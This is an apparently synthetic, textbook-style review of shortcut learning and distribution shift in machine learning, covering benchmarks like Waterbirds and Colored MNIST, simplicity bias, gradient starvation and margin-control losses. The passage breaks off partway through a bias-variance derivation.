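# Shortcut Learning, Inductive Bias and Generalisation Under Distribution Shift

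## Shortcuts, distribution shift and inductive bias

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers for a reason that holds only in its training data. If most of the cows in an image classifier's training images are in pastures, the classifier may learn to respond to grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach. Such a model can do very well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner.

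Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying shortcut learning because its shortcut is known. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of ocean, lakes or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and about 95% of the landbirds are on land. *ExMap* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, gives the exact counts. The last column below shows how many images a classifier would get right if it used only the background and labelled an image "waterbird" whenever it showed water.

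| Group | Training images | Correct from background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| All | 4,795 | 4,555 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 out of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, even though it misclassifies every image in two of the four groups. Its accuracy drops to 50% on a test set that spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds.

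Real networks do not go quite that far. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the group where it did worst. The average barely reflects this gap because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a model could misclassify 40% of them and its average accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point.

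### Features, groups and environments

The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every distribution of interest. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data, but that relation can change. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also defines spurious features by their tendency to change when the data distribution shifts. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and scores well on data like the training data.

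A spurious correlation can reflect a real pattern in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), separates such correlations from those that come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Which features count as spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious.

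Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. Groups appear nowhere in this formula. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The pure background rule scores 95% by the average and zero by this measure.

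CelebA, another commonly used dataset, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the training photographs show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is below 5, with a random quarter of the labels flipped. Each digit is red or green, and its colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one part of the training data, 10% in another and 90% in the test data. A model trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) classified 87.4% of the training examples correctly, but only 17.1% of the test examples.

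Models learn the shortcut for different reasons in the two datasets. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training label correctly 80% or 90% of the time, while the flipped labels limit any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy, so minimising training error leads a model to use colour. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time, so if a network relies on the background, the reason must lie in how gradient training works.

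The two parts of the Colored MNIST training data are environments, which are sources of data that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cow pictures from two countries. If 80% of the pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from the other do, the link between cows and grass varies, which is evidence that grass is not what makes an animal a cow. Pooling the pictures loses that evidence, yet dataset builders routinely pool data. The original digits behind MNIST came from different writers working under different conditions, and the people who prepared the popular version shuffled them so that the training and test sets had a similar mix.

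### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The two distributions can differ in two ways. Correlation shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as when red goes with small digits in training but with large digits in testing. Diversity shift is a change in which inputs occur, with their relation to the labels unchanged, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on cartoons. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, the older statistical term for a change in the inputs alone.

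Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into numbers. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two distributions (the set $\mathcal{S}$), and others occur in both (the set $\mathcal{T}$). Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

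$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The square root keeps features that hardly ever appear from counting for much.

Waterbirds is a simple example if the background is the only $z$. Both backgrounds occur in training and at test, so $\mathcal{S}$ is empty and the diversity shift is zero. In training, 85% of pictures with a water background show a waterbird, against 1.6% of those with a land background. Both figures become 23% in a test set that splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds and keeps the same overall share of waterbirds. The second formula then gives a correlation shift of about 0.35.

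Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured have a lot of one kind of shift and little of the other, and most of the training methods they compared beat ERM on at most one kind. They also estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the ImageNet photograph benchmark and its remake, ImageNet-V2, even though the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

### Why some inductive bias always decides

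Suppose every landbird in Waterbirds appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Each image can be encoded as two digits, the first for the bird's shape and the second for the background, with 0 for land and 1 for water. The training data then labels (0,0) as a landbird and (1,1) as a waterbird, but has no examples of (0,1) or (1,0). Each of these unseen inputs could take either label, so four rules have zero training loss. They predict "waterbird" when the shape digit is 1, when the background digit is 1, when both are 1, or when at least one is 1, and "landbird" otherwise. Adding more photographs of the same two kinds, however many, would not distinguish between these rules.

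Even when several rules fit the training data equally well, training ends with one network and therefore one rule. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some of these rules over others, and no learning method can do without it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single model is best on every problem.

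A small experiment shows an inductive bias at work. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network, which had three fully connected layers, learned location, and once the shapes could appear anywhere its accuracy fell to chance. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken that shortcut. (It might still have counted pixels.)

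The 240 exceptions in the real Waterbirds rule out the pure background rule, but not the background rule plus a memorised list of those exceptions, so the training data still fit more than one rule. An overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example, can memorise such a list. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained labelled every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on its worst group was only 60%. This is what one would expect if the network had partly relied on memorising the exceptions.

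"Bias" has two other meanings in this field. Statistical bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over many training runs and samples. Variance is how much the predictions differ between those runs and samples, and a standard formula splits a model's expected error between the two. Dataset bias is a systematic pattern in the data, such as cows appearing on grass. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, several papers use the term as another name for spurious correlations.

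The stars and moons example shows all three kinds of bias. The link between location and category is a dataset bias. The fully connected layers treat each position separately, which is an inductive bias that lets the network classify by location. If every retrained network does so, their average prediction on relocated shapes is wrong, which is statistical bias. Because these are different senses of "bias", convolutions could add inductive bias while lowering statistical bias. Usage varies, though. Geirhos and colleagues count the training data among the sources of inductive bias, along with the architecture, loss function and optimiser.

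### What a held-out test set can detect

The usual way to check a model is to shuffle the data, set some aside and test on that part after training. This works well for detecting overfitting, because a rule that memorises the training images will fail on new ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe decision rules as nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those still work when the source changes. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when the source changes. The held-out data contain the same correlation that the shortcut learned from the training data, so the test cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

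In Waterbirds, a random tenth of the training images would have roughly the same 95-to-5 mix as the rest, so the background rule would score about 95% on it. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. Scoring each group separately helps, but it requires background labels and enough images of the rare groups. A thousand images drawn like the training set would include only about 12 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set for this reason, which they could do only because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves.

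### Two cases from medical imaging

Hospitals and scanners leave marks on medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image revealed the hospital, but in a sample of NIH images, most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

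The source matters because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 on images from Indiana, the third hospital system. Much of the 0.931 seems to have come from distinguishing between the two hospitals.

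Hospitals differ in many ways, and the Indiana set had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so those comparisons are rough. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the internal held-out test and 0.732 in Indiana. Rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH strengthened the shortcut, which raised the internal score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

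Neural networks can tell scanners apart even when they are the same commercial model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and detects the sound that comes back. Their patient data came from two scanners of the same model and covered 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease. Even after the team corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and depth, a network told the two scanners apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

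The team then varied how strongly scanner and disease were correlated in the training data. A model trained with a correlation of −0.5 did well on test sets with the same or a stronger correlation, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. A model trained on balanced data performed consistently across the test sets. The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, a level that could arise by chance in a small study or because two clinics see different patients. A second network design, a transformer, showed the same pattern. However, the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so two identical machines might differ less.

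The balanced model also shows that a readable scanner fingerprint is not necessarily a shortcut. Its early layers still carried plenty of information about the scanner, but its error rates did not differ notably between the two machines. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the same point about large pretrained models. Being able to decode the hospital from a model's internal representation does not prove that its predictions depend on the hospital. Showing that requires a test in which the correlation between hospital and label changes. The review cites one such test, PathoROB, which covered 20 pathology models and images from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped tissue images more by centre than by biology. When the testers deliberately tied centre to label, the models that made these technical cues more accessible made more errors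 downstream.

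## Why gradient training favours the shortcut

A network could reach zero training loss on Waterbirds using only the bird, yet trained networks still rely on the background. According to one family of explanations, the shortcut is a simpler function of the input, so training finds it first, and little error is then left to drive further learning. Another applies even to linear classifiers, where no feature is simpler than any other. The shortcut lets these classifiers fit their training data with smaller weights.

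### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. In a "linear" coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 that are 5-slab, and each alone determines the label.

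Shuffling a coordinate's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged, so a drop in performance shows that the trained network used that coordinate. The score measures how well the network still ranks positives above negatives, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. Shuffling the linear coordinate lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates at once left the score at 1.0 and the network's confidence unchanged. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in a test with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear coordinate was removed.

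An image version of the experiment placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing the same digit with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when given the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could correctly classify only 95% of the examples, while each 7-slab coordinate could classify all of them. The networks reached 94% to 95% test accuracy, which fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the linear coordinate. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had probably memorised many of the training examples that the linear coordinate misclassifies, much as the ResNet-50 seems to have done on Waterbirds. Tuning the learning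 rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Averaging several independently trained networks did not lead to use of the complex features, and neither did adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, on data with a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and noise. The weights on the linear coordinate end up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the slab weights barely move from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous definition of the bias for such networks. Earlier work had mostly demonstrated the bias on semi-synthetic data. All the features in Shah and colleagues' datasets keep their relation to the label at test time,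 so none is spurious, and the link to shortcuts rests on the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be the simple ones.

### Gradient starvation

Learning the simple feature first would do no harm if the network then went on to learn the others. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explained why it often does not. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and let $f(x)$ be the network's output. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and its slope are then

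$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope of the loss determines how much an example changes the weights. It falls 75-fold, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the model has learned enough from the background to give a typical picture of a gull on water a margin of 5, that picture contributes almost nothing more to learning what a gull looks like.

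The formal definition compares trained networks. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$. In words, strengthening one feature leaves the network responding less to another. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy when two features have unequal strengths and appear together in the same examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

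They also showed the effect in two dimensions, using a network with 500 hidden units and two crescent-shaped classes. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the crescents were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network stopped using the vertical axis, even though its boundary then ran very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

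Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$. This discourages very confident predictions, so no single feature can push the margins so high that the gradients vanish. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The 68.4% figure is optimistic because the researchers tuned their settings on the test environment. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points.

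Spectral decoupling weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. When the digit was erased and only colour remained, both the ordinary network and the decoupled one followed colour and scored 9.4%. The decoupled network was less confident in those predictions than the ordinary one, which was completely confident, so shape could override colour in the decoupled network when both were present.

### Suppression and recovery of the core feature

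LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that the early lead and the later suppression both occur in an ordinary two-layer network, without the linear approximation. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, function). The third value matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. Because the third value correlates with the label on its own, the first gradient steps increase the network's reliance on it. Neither of the first two values correlates with the label on its own, and the initial gradient towards their combination is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

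Let $\gamma$ be the size of the margin that the spurious feature produces, and let $\psi(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. The spurious weight then grows at a rate proportional to

$$(1-\lambda)\bigl(1-\psi(\gamma)\bigr) - \lambda\,\psi(\gamma) = 1-\lambda-\psi(\gamma).$$

Examples that match the shortcut push the weight up, while the exceptions push it down. The upward push weakens as the matching examples' margins grow. A larger $\gamma$ exponentially slows the growth of the XOR weights. If $\lambda$ is far below $1/\log d$, the exceptions are too few to stop the shortcut within the training run. As $d$ grows, accuracy then approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

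With a constant share of exceptions, the two pushes balance at $\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. In simulations with a large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut weights peaked and then shrank, though the network never fully lost the shortcut. After about 500 steps, several neurons that did not carry the shortcut learned XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this recovery only for an idealised single neuron.

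Weak gradients from the examples that match the shortcut can also help a model learn the core feature, because the exceptions then have most of the influence on training. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to read five integers between 0 and 19 and predict whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. They varied the share $r$ of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and tested on 2,048 sequences on which it is always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 runs got all of these sequences right at some checkpoint. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input.

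| Network | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is shortcut saturation. At $r=0.9$ the network quickly fits nearly all the matching examples, and their gradients shrink towards zero. By the end of training, the exceptions in the largest network produced on average 17 times as much gradient as the matching examples, compared with equal amounts at $r=0.5$. A strong gradient from the exceptions was not enough by itself. The one-layer, one-head network never escaped the shortcut at $r=0.9$, even though its exceptions produced about 9 times as much gradient as its matching examples. Chou and Hoang suggest that the two rules compete for the same parameters in one layer, and that a second layer leaves room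 for the correct rule.

The benefit of imbalance held up better than the capacity threshold. In four versions of the task, two-layer networks did no better at the ratio where the shortcut carries no information than at any other ratio tested. But in a version where the target was the sum's remainder after division by 3, a one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 8. With stronger weight decay, 21 runs of the largest network reached a perfect score at $r=0.9$, but 15 later lost it. The gradient measurements are correlational, and nobody has yet shown the effect on natural data.

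Batch size may affect recovery as well. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned colour almost at once, while the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour. Their theory treats training examples as players in a game and predicts that full-batch training favours the shortcut. It assumes a squared-error loss and a network that already has separate parts for colour and shape.

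### Two ways a linear classifier fails

In all these examples except Colored MNIST, the core feature was plainly harder to compute than the shortcut. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for failures in tasks without this difference in difficulty. They required the core feature to determine the label perfectly and to have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature could take only two values in training, and it had to be independent of the core feature given the label and occupy its own coordinate. They then studied linear classifiers on these tasks.

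The smallest such task has one core coordinate, equal to $y$, and one spurious coordinate, equal to $y$ in a share $p$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, matching examples have margin $w_c + w_s$ and exceptions have margin $w_c - w_s$. On linearly separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here those weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, because any nonzero $w_s$ lowers the margin of one kind of example and $w_c$ must grow to compensate. So the classifier ought to ignore the shortcut even when $p$ is 0.99.

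Real data differ from this toy task in their geometry. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, larger training sets required larger weights, perhaps because they contain more unusual digits. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the size of the core weights that fit the whole training set, and $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ the size of those that fit only the exceptions. There are few exceptions, so $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ is much smaller than $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, and this gap is the geometric skew.

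Suppose the classifier gives the shortcut a weight of 1, with the spurious coordinate again equal to ±1. Matching examples get a margin of 1 from that alone. Exceptions start at −1, so the core weights have to supply them with 2, which takes weights of size $2\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$. As long as these do not push matching examples to the wrong side, the shortcut gives the smaller solution whenever

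$$1 + 4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2 < \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2.$$

With $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert = 10$ and $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert = 2$, that is 17 against 100. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in simplified form, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert} - 1.$$

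If the ratio of the two sizes is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the shortcut reduces margins that may be only 1 by at least 1.6. If the two sizes are equal, the upper bound is zero, so the classifier ignores the shortcut.

The other failure, the statistical skew, occurs even in the two-coordinate task, because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier so slowly. It is easiest to see with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. In continuous time the weights follow

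$$\frac{dw_s}{dt} = e^{-w_c}\left(p\,e^{-w_s} - (1-p)\,e^{w_s}\right), \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = e^{-w_c}\left(p\,e^{-w_s} + (1-p)\,e^{w_s}\right).$$

Both weights start at zero, where the shortcut's weight grows at a rate of $2p-1$ and the core weight at a rate of 1. For $p = 0.95$ the shortcut therefore starts out growing nine-tenths as fast. Its weight levels off where the bracket reaches zero, at $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, but only like $\ln t$, because the factor $e^{-w_c}$ shrinks every later update. Hence

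$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} \approx \frac{\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

For $p = 0.95$, reducing this ratio to 0.1 takes about 1,600 times as long as reducing it to 0.2. The numerator contains the same logarithm as the balance point in the XOR model because in both cases the shortcut stops growing where the gradients from matching examples and exceptions cancel. Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds that shrink at this $1/\ln t$ rate for every task that meets their conditions and has no geometric skew.

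The leftover weight does not reduce accuracy in the two-coordinate task, because the exceptions are also classified correctly. But it can cause errors if the spurious feature is stronger at test time than in training. To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra harm must come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

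### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated two properties that gradient starvation combines in the "strength" of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two hidden features and controlled both properties, raising availability by multiplying a feature's signal by a larger factor. Shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

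When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear (ReLU) units was enough to produce it.

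A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks showed the same contrast between linear and ReLU networks. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ a number that rises with its predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. In a ReLU network, a sufficiently amplified shortcut can therefore outweigh a more predictive core feature. The analysis relies on several approximations, including a quadratic approximation of the exact ReLU formula.

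In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. On images drawn from Waterbirds, they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for the statistically best classifier. It recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. Backgrounds may be such effective shortcuts partly because they fill most of the picture.

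### Large margins and margin control

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, which seems to conflict with the linear failures that Nagarajan and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data. No linear classifier fits every example there, so the best fit is unique and rescaling a feature does not change its predictions. When the data are separable, many classifiers fit perfectly, and training favours those with smaller weights. A more available feature then has an advantage because it produces the same margin with a smaller weight.

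Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built their explanation on this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their linear task has a core coordinate equal to the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is 10 times as large, and 298 coordinates of random noise. They trained a model on 1,000 examples and tested it with the correlation reversed. The model reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

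In a training set with a single exception, the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, but the shortcut needs only 0.1 to do so for all examples except the exception. The exception's noise coordinates form a vector of length about 17, so a weight vector of length about 0.06 in the same direction raises its margin by 1. The shortcut plus a memorised exception therefore fits everything with weights of total size around 0.2, even after allowing for the disturbance to other examples. Memorising more exceptions requires larger weights. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut and the number of noise coordinates are large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance, because memorised noise does not recur. The failure does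 not require overparameterisation, since it can occur in a model with fewer parameters than training examples, though model size does affect worst-group error.

They therefore proposed aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. The shortcut raises the margins of matching examples and lowers those of exceptions, so requiring equal margins discourages its use. In their linear task, with more examples than coordinates, they proved that any classifier with equal positive margins uses the core feature alone. They used this idea to design four margin-control losses, each of which discourages margins beyond a certain point. In the formulas below, $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $m$ is the margin, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $T$, $u$ and $\lambda$ are settings. The scores are worst-group accuracies in percent. The first number in each pair comes from tuning with group labels in the validation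 data and the second from tuning without them. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic".

| Method | Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $\ell(m)$ | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-damp | $\ell\bigl(m(1-\sigma(m/T))\bigr)$ | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | $\ell(m)$ up to $m=u$, then $\ell(2u-m)$ | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
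| Marg-log | $\ell(m)+\lambda\log(1+m^2)$ | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | $\ell(m)+\lambda m^2$ | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat ERM on all three datasets, and none needed group labels for the training examples. Each average comes from only two runs, and the ERM score of 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. That score is also far above the roughly 40% that Pezeshki et al. and Sagawa et al. reported for ERM, so much of the apparent gain from a new loss can depend on how well researchers tune the baseline. Puli et al. found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted ERM's score on CelebA by more than 20 points, and suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing.

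The list includes spectral decoupling, although Pezeshki and colleagues derived it from gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues argue that their own account explains the method better, because spectral decoupling works in their linear task, where an assumption of the starvation theory fails. They also object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. This objection is less convincing now that the XOR proof has shown that the suppression lasts until the end of training, though the proof applies only when exceptions are extremely rare.

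The argument for equal margins assumes that the core feature determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. That is not true of Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped. A rule based on shape gives the digits with flipped labels negative margins, and a network can raise those margins to the common level only by using colour or memorising the digits. Even when the core feature does determine the label, the uniqueness proof does not cover overparameterised networks, which can reach equal margins in many ways. All the networks in the table are overparameterised.

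## Bias and variance when the test distribution changes

Some shortcuts appear in every training run and others in only some. Averaging several trained models cancels errors that vary between runs but leaves errors that all the runs share. The standard decomposition of expected error counts the shared errors as bias and the varying errors as variance. Both can change when the test data come from a new distribution, even though the model stays the same.

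### The decomposition under shift

Suppose the label is $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $f_D$ be the model that comes out of one training run $D$, with its own random sample of data, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of $f_D(x)$ over all such runs. The expected squared error at $x$ is

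$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f_D(x))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{(g(x)-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

To derive this, we write the error as the sum of $g(x)-\bar f(x)$, $\bar f(x)-f_D(x)$ and $\varepsilon$. When we square the sum, the cross terms average to zero because $\bar f(x)-f_D(x)$ and $\varepsilon$ have mean zero and are independent.

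The error on a whole test distribution $q$ is the average of this expression over inputs from $q$:

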